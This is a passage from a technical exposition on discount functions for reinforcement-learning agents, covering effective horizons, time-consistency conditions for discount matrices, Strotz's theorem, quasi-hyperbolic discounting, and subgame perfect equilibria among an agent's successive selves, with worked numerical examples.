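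The horizon can also grow without bound if the ratio does not tend to 1. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, the weights form a staircase: 1 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2, 1/16 at steps 3 and 4, 1/64 at steps 5 to 8, and so on. The weight drops to a quarter of its value at the end of every stair. From step 2 on, each stair contains half of the mass that remains at its start, so the half-mass horizon at that point is the length of the stair. This length doubles from one stair to the next, so the horizon grows roughly in proportion to age.

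Dividing the agent's age by its quasi-horizon gives the ratio tγ_t/Γ_t, which can distinguish the unbounded cases. Hutter lists this ratio for several sequences and, in 2006, uses it to state conditions under which the horizon grows at least, or at most, in proportion to age. For weights that never increase, the ratio classifies the sequences as follows.

| Growth of the horizon | Share of the present step, γ_t/Γ_t | Age divided by quasi-horizon, tγ_t/Γ_t | Examples |
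|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | stays above some positive number | grows at least in proportion to t | geometric |
| Slower than age | tends to 0 | tends to infinity | sub-geometric |
| In proportion to age | tends to 0 | tends to a positive number | quadratic (1), power (β − 1) |
| Faster than age | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | near-harmonic |

Some sequences fit none of these rows. Hutter constructs one by joining geometric and near-harmonic stretches. Each geometric stretch continues until the quasi-horizon is less than 1/n of the agent's age, and the near-harmonic stretch after it continues until the quasi-horizon is more than n times the age. Then n increases by one and the pattern repeats. Each stretch is scaled to fit the previous one so the weights never increase. The agent keeps switching between short-sighted and far-sighted periods, and the swings grow relative to its age.

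The growth class describes only the long run. The near-harmonic horizon grows faster than that of any power sequence, but at age 100 its half-mass value is about 10^4, compared with about 10^32 for the power sequence with β = 1.01. It overtakes that sequence only at about age 10^30. The sub-geometric horizon grows without limit, but its half-mass value stays below that of a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 until about age 2,400. A designer who knows roughly how long the agent will run should therefore compute the horizon at the ages it will reach, as well as checking the growth class.

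### Horizons and decisions

The effective horizon measures where the discount weight lies, which is not enough to predict when an agent will act. In the investment example, investing is better than never investing exactly when the half-mass horizon is longer than ten steps. A quadratic agent meets this condition at step 11 but waits until step 24 to invest, because the best time to invest depends on individual weights, and the half-mass horizon gives little information about them.

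The gap is even larger for power weights with β = 1.01. At the start, the half-mass horizon is close to 10^30 steps, and investing at once is much better than never investing. Yet the agent works for ten steps and invests at step 11, because (s/(s + 10))^1.01 is still below 1/2 at step 10. No β above 1 leads to an earlier investment. The agent that can postpone a single payment of (k − 1)/k behaves similarly. With near-harmonic weights, it takes a payment of 1/2 at step 2, although its half-mass horizon grows roughly with the square of its age.

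Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between a small immediate reward and a large delayed one. With power weights, the agent took the small reward at first, then switched to the large one as it aged and stayed with it. They attribute the switch to the growing effective horizon, but the more direct cause is that the weight of the delayed reward rises relative to that of the immediate one, as in the choice between $1 and $1.10.

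A single horizon also gives little information about the shape of a sequence. At age 69, a quadratic agent has the same half-mass horizon as a geometric agent with γ = 0.99, but its 1% horizon is 6,831 steps instead of 459. It also gives the present reward 1/70 of the total weight, compared with 1/100 for the geometric agent. The quadratic agent therefore gives more weight to both the immediate and the very distant future, and less to the time in between. Reporting both the half-mass and the 1% horizon shows such differences. The 1% horizon is always about 6.6 times the half-mass horizon for geometric weights, apart from rounding, and 99 times for quadratic weights.

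Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still determine which action is best. Suppose a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 has two actions that lead to the same rewards for 1,000 steps. After that, the first gives a reward of 1 at every step and the second gives 0. The values differ by only 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, but an agent that computes them exactly will choose the first action. A planner that looks 459 steps ahead will rate the two actions equally. Lamont and colleagues had a similar problem with their ten-step search, which was too short to detect a more delayed reward.

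## Checking that the agent will keep to its plans

An agent that replans at every step may drop the plan it made one step earlier. The quadratic agent in the investment example kept its plan to invest at step 24, which it had made at step 1. With other weights, an agent could reach the planned step and put the investment off again. Whether this can happen depends on how the agent's weights at one age compare with its weights at another.

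### Discount matrices

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the agent use a new list of weights at every age. The weight d^t_k is the one that the agent at time t gives to the reward at time k. (Their papers swap the letters, with k for the agent's age and t for the date of the reward.) All these weights together form a discount matrix. At time t, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

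d^t_t r_t + d^t_(t+1) r_(t+1) + d^t_(t+2) r_(t+2) + …,

given the history so far. It takes the first action of this policy, and at time t + 1 it searches again with the weights d^(t+1)_k.

A discount sequence corresponds to the matrix d^t_k = γ_k/Γ_t. A sliding discount is a matrix whose weights depend only on the delay, so d^t_k = w_(k−t) for some list w_0, w_1, w_2, …. Samuelson's model uses a sliding discount. Geometric discounting fits both descriptions, so the two kinds of discount are easy to confuse.

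A discount matrix is time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the policies optimal under the current weights are the same as those optimal under the weights of every earlier age. An agent can respond to new information without departing from its plan, because a policy already specifies an action for every history. For example, an agent that planned to cross a bridge unless it was closed keeps to its plan by turning back when it finds the bridge closed.

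### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for each age t, there is a constant α_t > 0 with

d^t_k = α_t d^1_k for all k ≥ t.

As the agent ages, the weights of the remaining dates may all grow or shrink by a common factor, but their proportions must stay the same. The weights need not have a finite sum, as long as the expected discounted reward still to come tends to zero over time, uniformly over all policies.

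One direction of the proof takes a single line. If the condition holds, the expected discounted reward of any policy from time t on is

Σ d^t_k E[r_k] = α_t Σ d^1_k E[r_k], summed over k ≥ t.

Multiplying every policy's value by the same positive constant does not change the order of the policies, so the agent at time t ranks the possible continuations as it did at time 1.

For the other direction, suppose the matrix is consistent, and consider an environment with a single choice at time t. The first option pays r at time k_1, the second pays 1 at a later time k_2, and there are no other rewards. At time 1, the agent values the options at r d^1_(k_1) and d^1_(k_2), and at time t, it values them at r d^t_(k_1) and d^t_(k_2).

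A date that has zero weight at one of the two ages must have zero weight at the other. Suppose instead that a date k_2 has positive weight at time 1 and zero weight at time t, and set r = 0. The agent strictly prefers the second option at time 1 but is indifferent between the options at time t, so the sets of optimal policies differ. The same argument works with the ages exchanged.

Suppose that the weights from time t on are not proportional. Then there are two dates k_1 < k_2 with positive weights for which the ratio d^1_(k_2)/d^1_(k_1) differs from d^t_(k_2)/d^t_(k_1). Let r be the midpoint of the two ratios, and let the agent choose between a reward of r at k_1 and a reward of 1 at k_2. It prefers the early reward at the age when the ratio is below r and the late reward at the age when the ratio is above r, so it changes its mind between time 1 and time t, which contradicts consistency.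 If r is above 1, as it can be when weights rise over time, dividing both rewards by r brings them back into the allowed range.

For example, suppose an agent gives rewards the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … at delays of 0, 1, 2, … steps. It can take a reward of r at step 2 or wait for a reward of 1 at step 3. The ratio of the later reward's weight to the earlier one's is 2/3 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 2. Let r be 7/12, which is halfway between these ratios. At step 1, the agent values the early reward at 0.29 and the later one at 0.33, so it plans to wait. At step 2, it values them at 0.58 and 0.50, so it takes the early reward.

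Every discount sequence satisfies the condition, with α_t = Γ_1/Γ_t. Conversely, in every consistent matrix, the weights at each later age are those of the first list, d^1, apart from scaling. A designer can therefore choose any weights for the agent at step 1, but that choice fixes its preferences at every later age.

The easiest way to check consistency in practice is to look at the ratio of neighbouring weights, d^t_(k+1)/d^t_k. If the weights are positive, the matrix is consistent exactly when this ratio does not depend on the agent's age t.

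| Discounting | Weight d^t_k | Ratio d^t_(k+1)/d^t_k | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^(k−t) | γ | yes |
| Power, by age | k^(−β) | (k/(k + 1))^β | yes |
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 1 before step m, 0 at step m | yes |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 if k − t < H, otherwise 0 | 0 at step t + H − 1 | no, for any finite H |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(k − t)) | (1 + κ(k − t))/(1 + κ(k − t + 1)) | no |
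| Changing γ, each treated as permanent | g(t)^(k−t) | g(t) | only if g is constant |

### Sliding weights must be geometric

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. In his model, the person divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period of continuous time. The best plan equalises discounted marginal satisfaction at all dates, because otherwise the person could improve the plan by moving some consumption from one date to another.

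A version with three periods shows how a person can depart from a plan. Suppose that spending c gives a satisfaction of ln c, so the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. With hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, a person with 110 plans to spend 60, 30 and 20. One period later, 50 is left and the weights for the two remaining periods are 1 and 1/2, so the person now wants to spend 33.3 and 16.7 instead of the planned 30 and 20.

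Strotz showed that a discount on delay avoids such revisions only if it shrinks at a constant percentage rate, which he called the harmony case. In discrete time, this follows from the characterisation theorem. For a sliding discount, the condition at t = 2 is w_(k−2) = α_2 w_(k−1) for every k ≥ 2. The weights are therefore geometric, each γ = 1/α_2 times the one before it.

A single departure from geometric weights can make an agent abandon its plan. Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic weights 1, bδ, bδ², …, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces to David Laibson. These are geometric except that every weight after the first is also multiplied by b. With δ = 0.99 and b = 0.7, a person plans to pass up 1 tomorrow for 1.2 the day after, because b applies to both rewards and 1.2 × 0.99 exceeds 1. Tomorrow, b applies only to the later reward,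 which is then worth 1.2 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.83, so the person takes the 1.

### Weights that depend on age

Strotz's theorem applies only to weights that depend on how far away a reward is from the present. In his example, he may give a glass of champagne on September 26 a special weight because the date is a certain time away, or because it is his birthday. Only the weight based on delay changes as the day approaches, and only that change causes inconsistency.

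A discount rate can vary with time and still give consistent preferences, as long as the ratio of the weights on any two dates is the same at every age. Later summaries often leave this out. *Structural Causal Decision Processes* attributes to Strotz the result that time-variant discount rates imply inconsistent preferences, and *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) describes geometric discounting with a constant factor as the only time-consistent discount function. Both are too strong as general statements. Quadratic discounting has a time-varying rate, since the ratio of neighbouring weights rises from 1/3 at step 1 towards 1, but it is consistent because the ratio for a given pair of dates doesn't change with age. Hutter made this point in 2006, when he asked whether any non-geometric discount leads to consistent policies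 and answered with weights indexed by age.

In the three-period spending problem, a person with quadratic discounting keeps to the original plan. The weights for steps 1 to 3 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, so a person with 90 plans to spend 60, 20 and 10. At step 2, 30 is left and the weights for the remaining steps are still in the ratio 1/6 to 1/12, so the person again chooses 20 and 10.

The term "preference reversal" adds to the confusion. Moghimi and colleagues use it for their agent that takes $1 at step 0 but waits for $1.10 at step 365. These choices involve different pairs of dates, so an agent can make both in a single plan at the start. It is inconsistent only if it later changes its mind about the same pair of dates.

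### Twenty now or fifty in three weeks

Many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would rather have $20 now than $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter cite this finding as a natural consequence of hyperbolic discounting. An agent that weights a reward d weeks away by 1/(1 + κd), with κ = 1 per week, values $50 in three weeks at 50/4 = 12.5, so it takes the $20 now. If both payments are three years further away, the $20 is worth 20/157 ≈ 0.13 and the $50 is worth 50/160 ≈ 0.31, so the agent prefers the $50.

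The agent continues to prefer the $50 until one week before the first payment, when the values are 20/2 and 50/5, both equal to 10. After that it prefers the $20.

A quadratic agent with one step per week values $20 at step s at 20/(s(s + 1)) and $50 three steps later at 50/((s + 3)(s + 4)). The second value is larger when s² − 3s − 8 is positive, so the agent takes the $50 if the first payment is at step 5 or later, and the $20 in the four earlier pairs. It judges each pair the same way from every earlier moment. The table shows the ratio of the agent's value for the $50 to its value for the $20, with the first payment at step 157 for the quadratic agent.

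| Weeks until the first payment | Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.41 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 2.41 |

A tester cannot distinguish these agents by questioning them on a single day. At step 4, the quadratic agent also takes $20 now over $50 in three weeks, but prefers the $50 if both payments are three years further away. The difference appears only if the tester asks about the same pair of dates again later. The example in the 2011 paper includes this second question. People who preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days chose the $100 when the 30 days had passed. A consistency test for an artificial agent likewise needs to fix two dates and ask about them at two different ages of the agent.

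### Delaying forever

Changing one's mind about $20 and $50 costs at most a few dollars, but Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an inconsistent agent loses everything. As in the earlier example of the postponed payment, the agent can collect only once, but the payment at step t is now t/(t + 1), giving 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The agent plans with a two-step window, giving weight 1 to the present and next rewards and 0 to all later ones.

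At step 1, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at step 2, and plans to collect at step 2. By step 2 the window has moved, so the agent compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at step 3, and plans to collect at step 3 instead. The next payment is always larger, so the agent never collects and earns nothing.

This discount matrix fails the test because the rewards at steps 2 and 3 have weights 1 and 0 at step 1, but weights 1 and 1 at step 2. A longer window does not help, because the agent always plans to collect at the last step in the window, and that step moves one step later each time the agent acts. An agent with a window of 1,000 steps earns nothing, whereas one whose window covers only the present step collects 1/2 immediately.

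An agent with any discount sequence, by contrast, collects after finitely many steps, as it planned to do from the start.

Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs with such windows, presumably because few games reward endless delay. The theorem covers all environments, so an agent with inconsistent weights may still behave well in the one where it runs. A designer who relies on this needs to know the environment's rewards.

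Lamont and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between a small immediate reward of 4 and a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start the route, but it never started the route. It earned 792 in 200 steps, compared with 33,000 for an agent that always follows the route. Their program compared each action with the one planned at the previous step. It flagged all 200 of this agent's actions as inconsistent, and none for agents with geometric discounting.

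The reported κ doesn't match their formula, though. With weights 1/(1 + κd) and κ = 1.8, starting on the route at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100, and taking the small reward first is worth about 4 + 1,000/11.8 = 89, so an exact planner would start immediately. Under the formula, an agent would delay endlessly only for κ above about 8. Their agents also became more patient as κ grew, but under the formula they should have become less patient. The program probably used a different formula from the printed one. The run still shows that a planner can postpone the same task at every step, but it doesn't show the value of κ at which this begins.

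### Raising γ as the agent ages

Changing γ over time, for example raising it to make an agent more far-sighted, breaks the condition if the agent always plans as if the current value will last forever. If g(t) is the value in use at time t, the weights are d^t_k = g(t)^(k−t). The ratio of neighbouring weights is then g(t), which changes whenever γ does. Hutter noted briefly in 2006 that one cannot consistently adapt γ to the agent's age.

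Gan and colleagues work through a case in which γ falls. An agent can take a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 it uses γ = 0.95, values the options at 85.7 and 89.6, and plans to take the 110. At step 1 it uses γ = 0.75, values them at 56.3 and 46.4, and switches to the 100. If γ rises instead, the agent first plans to take the 100 and later switches to the 110.

In the investment example, a geometric agent invests immediately if γ is above about 0.933 and otherwise never invests. Suppose γ is 0.9 for the first 1,000 steps and 0.95 afterwards. During the first 1,000 steps the agent plans never to invest, but it invests once γ rises. A quadratic agent also works first and invests later, but it plans to do so from step 1. An observer who sees only the actions cannot tell which kind of agent took them.

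Raising γ over time can also make an agent delay forever. This happens to the earlier agent that may collect t/(t + 1) once if γ follows g(t) = 1 − 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), which gives 5/6, 11/12, 19/20 and so on. At step 1, collecting now is worth 0.500, collecting at step 2 is worth 2/3 × 5/6 = 0.556, and collecting at step 3 is worth 0.521, so the agent plans to collect at step 2. At step 2, γ is 11/12, so collecting now is worth 0.667 and collecting at step 3 is worth 0.688, and the agent waits again. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never collects. With the slower schedule g(t) = t/(t + 1), it would collect 1/2 at step 1.

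The remedy is to use each factor only for its own step. If g(1), g(2), g(3), … are the factors, the weights

γ_k = g(1) g(2) … g(k − 1), with γ_1 = 1,

form an ordinary list of weights by age, and the agent is consistent. With g(t) = t/(t + 2), this gives 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/10, …, which are the quadratic weights multiplied by 2. At step 3, an agent that treats the current factor of 3/5 as permanent gives steps 3, 4 and 5 the weights 1, 0.6 and 0.36. The consistent agent already takes into account that its next factor will be 4/6, and uses 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

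A designer can also multiply the factors before running the agent to check whether they rise too fast. For the sequence 5/6, 11/12, 19/20, …, the product stays above a positive constant, so the weights have an infinite sum.

### Restarting the clock

Power weights depend on the agent's age, so the agent needs a clock that never resets. If a program computes the weight k^(−β) from the delay instead of the absolute step, the weights become (k − t + 1)^(−β), which are hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 and exponent β. This mistake makes a consistent discount inconsistent, although the formula in the code looks the same.

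A single restart has a similar effect. Suppose a quadratic agent at step 99 knows that at step 100 it will have a choice between $1 at once and $1.10 one step later. It plans to wait, as a quadratic agent does in every such choice after step 20. If an engineer then restarts the program and the clock returns to 1, the agent's half-mass horizon drops from about 100 steps to 1, and the agent takes the dollar.

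Repeated clock restarts can stop the agent from ever carrying out a plan. In the investment example, a quadratic agent invests when its clock reaches 24. If the clock restarts every 20 steps and the agent doesn't expect this, it always plans to invest in the near future and never does. It earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 1.

Restarts do no harm if the environment restarts at the same moment, because no plan then extends past the restart. They also do no harm to an agent that discounts geometrically, because moving its clock back by T steps divides all its future weights by γ^T and leaves their proportions unchanged. Strotz's theorem implies that only geometric weights give this protection against a restart at any time.

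### Weights that are almost consistent

Computers round numbers, so even geometric weights may fail the exact condition. Lattimore and Hutter show that small violations have small costs. They measure the cost by the regret at time one. This is the value, under the weights d^1, of the best plan at step 1, minus the value under the same weights of what the agent will actually do. The distance between the weights at two successive ages is

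Δ_t = Σ |d^t_k − d^(t+1)_k|, summed over k ≥ t + 1.

Let n be the first step from which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε to the agent at step 1, whatever policy it follows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the continuity theorem gives

regret at time one ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_(n−1).

The proof replaces the weights one age at a time. It starts with the gap between the rewards of the original plan and the agent's actual rewards, weighted by d^1. Replacing d^1 with d^2 changes this gap by at most Δ_1. Under d^2, the plan that the agent makes at step 2 is at least as good as the original one, so exchanging the plans cannot make the gap smaller. The proof repeats these two moves up to step n, after which the rewards matter at most ε to the agent at step 1. The later version of the bound drops a term that was in the 2011 version, the distance between the weights at steps 1 and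 n.

For example, suppose the program recomputes the geometric weights (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), with γ = 0.99, at every age with a relative error of at most one in ten million. The distances Δ_t then add up to less than 0.00002, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. Lattimore and Hutter also use the theorem to bound the value lost by cutting off a planner's search at a fixed depth.

The weights need a common scale before one applies the bound. Geometric weights in the form γ^(k−t) start again from 1 at every age, so each Δ_t equals 1 and the bound is useless, even though the agent is consistent. Multiplying the weights at each age t by γ^(t−1) makes every Δ_t zero without changing the agent's choices.

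A small regret at step 1 also does not guarantee good behaviour later, because rewards far beyond the effective horizon hardly count in it. Judging the agent at a later age requires computing the regret with the discount weights of that age.

The distances can add up to a total loss even when each is modest. Lattimore and Hutter construct an example for any length. In the twelve-step version, at each step up to 10, the agent gives a weight of 1 to every later reward up to step 11 and no weight to the present one. It walks along a path that it can leave at any step. If it leaves at step j, it receives 1 − 0.01^(j−1) at every step from j to 11, which is 0 for j = 1, 0.99 for j = 2 and 0.9999 for j = 3. If it never leaves, it receives a single reward of 0.01 at step 12.

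At step 1 the agent plans to leave at step 2, for a value of 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. At step 2 it ignores the present reward, so it loses nothing by leaving one step later and gets slightly more reward from then on. It makes the same decision at every step up to 10. At step 11 it gives weight only to step 12, and that weight is 0.01, so it stays on the path and collects the final 0.01. The agent at step 1 gives that reward no weight, so the regret is the full 9.9. The bound is 10.02. Each list of weights differs from the next by about 1, a tenth of the total weight at step 1.

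## What an agent should do when its discounting is inconsistent

An agent is called naive if it plans at every step as if its weights will never change, as the agent that postponed its payment forever did. A precommitting agent restricts its later choices so that it has to carry out its current plan. A game-playing agent predicts what it will choose under its later weights and picks its current action accordingly. Economists often speak of an agent's "selves", one for each step, each with its own weights and control over a single action.

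### One choice, three agents

These agents behave differently in a small example from Lattimore and Hutter. At step 1, the agent weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and receive nothing afterwards. Otherwise, it receives 1 at step 1 and chooses at step 2 between receiving 3 immediately and receiving 1 followed by 3 at step 3.

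At step 1, taking the 4 is worth 2 × 4 = 8, the path with rewards 1, 1, 3 is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, and the path with rewards 1, 3, 0 is worth 2 + 3 = 5. A naive agent therefore passes up the 4 and plans to follow the path worth 9. At step 2, however, taking the 3 is worth 3 × 3 = 9 and waiting is worth 3 + 3 = 6, so the agent takes the 3 and ends up on the path that was worth only 5 at step 1.

A game-playing agent works backwards and sees that its later self would take the 3. This rules out the path worth 9 and leaves a choice between 8 and 5, so the agent takes the 4.

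| Agent | Rewards received | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Precommitting | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Game-playing | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |

Both selves would be better off with the precommitting agent's path than with the game-playing agent's choice. They can't follow that path unless something binds the second self, because that self gains by taking the 3 when it can.

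Lattimore and Hutter's example of such binding is a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening. In the numerical example, suppose that removing the option of taking the 3 reduces the reward at step 1 by c. Binding is then worth 9 − 2c, which is more than the 4 as long as c is below 0.5. A naive agent would not give up even a small reward to bind itself, since it expects to follow its plan anyway.

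Computing the plan that is best from the first step does not ensure that the agent will follow it. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, point out that earlier reinforcement learning methods for non-geometric discounting mainly compute this plan, called the precommitment policy.

### From consistent planning to subgame perfection

Strotz discussed all three responses in 1955. He recommended that a person who can't commit to future choices pick the best plan that they will actually follow. Robert Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968) and Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari's *On the Existence of a Consistent Course of Action when Tastes are Changing* (1973) developed this into a theory of games between a person's selves at different times. Lattimore and Hutter extended it to random, history-based environments and arbitrary discount matrices.

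Foresight can correct a person's expectations without changing their behaviour. In the three-period spending problem, the person with hyperbolic weights planned to spend 60, 30 and 20, but then spent 60, 33.3 and 16.7. A person with foresight knows that the next self will spend two thirds of whatever is left. With logarithmic satisfaction, these fixed shares only add a constant to the value of saving, so the best first amount is still 60 and the later amounts are also the same.

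The solution that game theorists use is a subgame perfect equilibrium. A policy π is subgame perfect if, for every step t and every history before t,

V^π ≥ V^π′, both computed with the weights d^t,

for every policy π′ that differs from π only in its actions at step t. No self can gain by changing its own action while all the others keep to the policy. The condition also covers histories that the policy never reaches. In the example, a subgame perfect policy must specify taking the 3 at step 2, although the agent takes the 4 and never gets there. Without this requirement, an equilibrium could depend on later selves doing things that they would refuse to do when the time came.

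If the weights are time-consistent, all selves rank the policies the same way. Lattimore and Hutter prove that naive, game-playing and ordinary optimal agents then achieve the same value.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a subgame perfect policy exists under the same conditions as their theorem on time-consistent weights. If there are finitely many actions and observations, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is enough that each self's weights have a finite sum.

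Backward induction can't be applied directly to an agent that runs forever, because it needs a last step. The proof therefore begins by defining, for each n, a shortened problem in which all rewards after step n are zero. Backward induction then gives a subgame perfect policy π_n for that problem.

By compactness, some subsequence of these solutions π_n converges to a policy π. There are only finitely many ways to act at step 1, so infinitely many of the π_n must agree there. Among those, infinitely many also agree at step 2, and so on. The policy π takes the agreed action at every step.

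Now suppose that π is not subgame perfect, and that the self at step t could gain c > 0 by deviating. Rewards after a sufficiently late step m contribute less than c/4 to this self's value, whatever the policy. Some π_n with n at least m agrees with π up to step m. Replacing π by π_n and cutting off the rewards after n changes the values of the policy and the deviation by less than c/4 each. The deviation would therefore still gain more than c/2 in the shortened problem, which contradicts the choice of π_n.

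### Too many equilibria

An equilibrium exists, but it need not be unique. For example, the agent with a two-step window that can collect a reward of t/(t + 1) once, at any step t, has two equilibria. Each self prefers to wait if it expects the next self to collect, because the reward will be larger, and prefers to collect if it expects the next self to wait, because its window would otherwise contain no reward. The selves must therefore alternate, so the only subgame perfect policies are to collect at odd steps and to collect at even steps. The agent receives 1/2 at step 1 under the odd policy and 2/3 at step 2 under the even one.

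Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose between the equilibria because it moves first, and that it should wait for the 2/3. But the second self can reason the same way, since it moves first in the rest of the game and would rather have the third self collect 3/4. If every self applies this rule, the agent never collects, just like the naive agent. Lattimore and Hutter leave open how a rational agent should choose among equilibria, and say that the question has received surprisingly little study.

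A further result shows that equilibrium behaviour is hard to describe in terms of discounting at all. If the example with the weights 2, 1, 2 starts one step later, a coin toss at step 1 can decide which of two versions the agent faces. In one version, the rewards are unchanged and the agent takes the 4. In the other, the tempting immediate reward is 1 instead of 3. The later self then prefers to wait, since 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 exceeds 3 × 1 = 3. The first self expects it to wait, and so chooses the path 1, 1, 3.

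No single list of weights reproduces both choices, except through ties. An agent with one fixed list compares 4, 0, 0 with 1, 1, 3 the same way in both versions, but the equilibrium agent picks the 4 in one and the longer path in the other. Its choice changes because of an option that it doesn't take in either version. Someone who tried to infer a discount sequence from this agent's actions would therefore fail, however many they saw.

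### The case for avoiding the problem

Lattimore and Hutter count the existence of multiple equilibria as a reason to use time-consistent weights. A game-playing agent must also know which weights it will have at every future step, whereas a consistent agent needs only one list of weights.

The designer of an artificial agent can usually get the precommitting agent's result without binding the agent's later choices, by assigning each weight in the first list to a fixed time step. If the agent in the example keeps the weights 2, 1 and 2 for steps 1, 2 and 3, it follows the path worth 9. The drawback is that the preferences of step 1 then govern every later step, although the designer may have no reason to favour them over the preferences of step 1,000.

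This argument does not apply to a model of people, whose discount weights nobody chooses. Dimitri and van Eijck, in *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, give the example of addiction. In the "rational addiction" model of the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, smokers consistently carry out a plan that takes the future consequences into account, so policy should prevent only the harm that smoking does to others. But many smokers want to quit but fail to. If they discount hyperbolically, smoking also harms them by their own standards, which leads to very different policy recommendations.

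Failing to carry out a stated intention is more direct evidence of inconsistency than choices like those between $20 and $50, because a consistent agent can also make those choices.

Dimitri and van Eijck also look for weights that would be consistent if the agent reconsidered only at fixed intervals, like an employer who reviews a salesman's bonus every twelve months. In their construction, each block of twelve monthly weights is a scaled copy of the previous block, but the weight of an immediate payment doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose the first block has twelve weights of 0.9/12, and each later block has 0.9 times the weight of the one before. A year before a review, the employer values a payment due one month after the review 0.9 times as much as an equal payment due on the review day. On the review day, the employer values the later payment only 0.075 times as much, and so may still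 change their mind about payments due that day.

### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Much of the work on game-playing agents uses the quasi-hyperbolic weights 1, bδ, bδ², …, which have only one more parameter than geometric weights. When b is below 1, the agent is biased towards the present.

In a Markov decision process, one can look for a stationary equilibrium, in which every self uses the same rule for choosing an action from the current state. Let W(s) be the expected value of following the rule from state s with the geometric weights 1, δ, δ², …. It satisfies

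W(s) = E[r + δW(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the action follows the rule. The present self, however, chooses the action that maximises

E[r + bδW(s′)].

An equilibrium rule must pass this second test with the W it generates. In ordinary dynamic programming, the two expressions have the same discount factor, so improving the action also improves the value. Here, an action can be better for the present self but still lower W.

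A deterministic stationary equilibrium may not exist even with two states. Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per step. Repairing it takes one step, which earns nothing, and afterwards it earns 0.6 per step forever. With b = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, the unnormalized values to the present self are as follows.

| When the repair takes place | Value |
|---|---|
| Now | 41.58 |
| In one step | 41.66 |
| In two steps | 41.60 |
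| In three steps | 41.53 |
| Never | 35.15 |

A naive agent always plans to repair the machine at the next step and never does. Neither always repairing at once nor never repairing is an equilibrium. If every later self would repair at once, the present self would rather leave the repair to the next one, and if no later self ever would, the present self would repair the machine.

A rule that also depends on the time step can solve the problem. A self will wait up to two steps for a later self to repair the machine, but not three. The deterministic equilibria therefore assign the repair to every third step, starting at step 1, 2 or 3. In a stationary randomised equilibrium, each self that finds the machine unrepaired repairs it with a probability of about 0.43 and expects a return of 41.58. With an assigned repair step, the selves expect 41.58, 41.60 or 41.66, so none is worse off and some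 are better off.

In this example, there are three deterministic equilibria even though no self is indifferent between two repair dates. Lattimore and Hutter's remark that the equilibrium is unique if different policies always have different values therefore does not hold in general. Their reasoning works if backward induction has a last step to start from.

Because deterministic equilibria do not always exist, Cao and Wang use randomised rules, as do several of the researchers they review. Researchers have proved that stationary randomised equilibria exist for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, even with a continuum of states, if the probabilities of the next state vary smoothly enough with the action. Deterministic stationary equilibria exist under further conditions.

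*Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* presents what its abstract describes as the first model-free algorithm for finding such an equilibrium. The algorithm learns from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. The evidence for it is a brief two-timescale analysis, a method for studying algorithms that update some estimates much faster than others.

The loss from present bias depends on the task. Kılıç, Canbolat and Güneş (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes*, compared quasi-hyperbolic with geometric discounting in machine maintenance, health behaviour and inventory control. They measured the loss under geometric discounting and found that it depended mainly on the present bias.

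### Computing equilibria when γ changes

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't give a way to compute one, because it doesn't specify which of the shortened solutions to keep. Gan and colleagues found a method for agents that, at each step t, use a different geometric factor g(t) and treat it as permanent.

Gan and colleagues assume that g(t) converges to a limit at which no two policies tie by coincidence. They prove that a finite process has such ties at only finitely many values of γ. The investment example has one, at about 0.933, where investing at once and never investing are equally good. If the limit of g(t) is not one of these values, all selves from some step T on have the same optimal policies, and the algorithm can assign one policy to all of them. It then works backwards from T − 1 to the start. Each self has to evaluate the whole path up to T with its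 own factor, so the computation grows with the square of T.

The resulting behavior can look odd. In one example, the first self uses γ = 0.1 and all later selves use 0.8. In the starting state, an agent that always used 0.1 would stay where it is, and one that always used 0.8 would move to a second state. The first self anticipates that if it stayed, the next self would make a move that gives no reward at first, so it goes to a third state instead, for a reward of 4 now and 3 at every later step.

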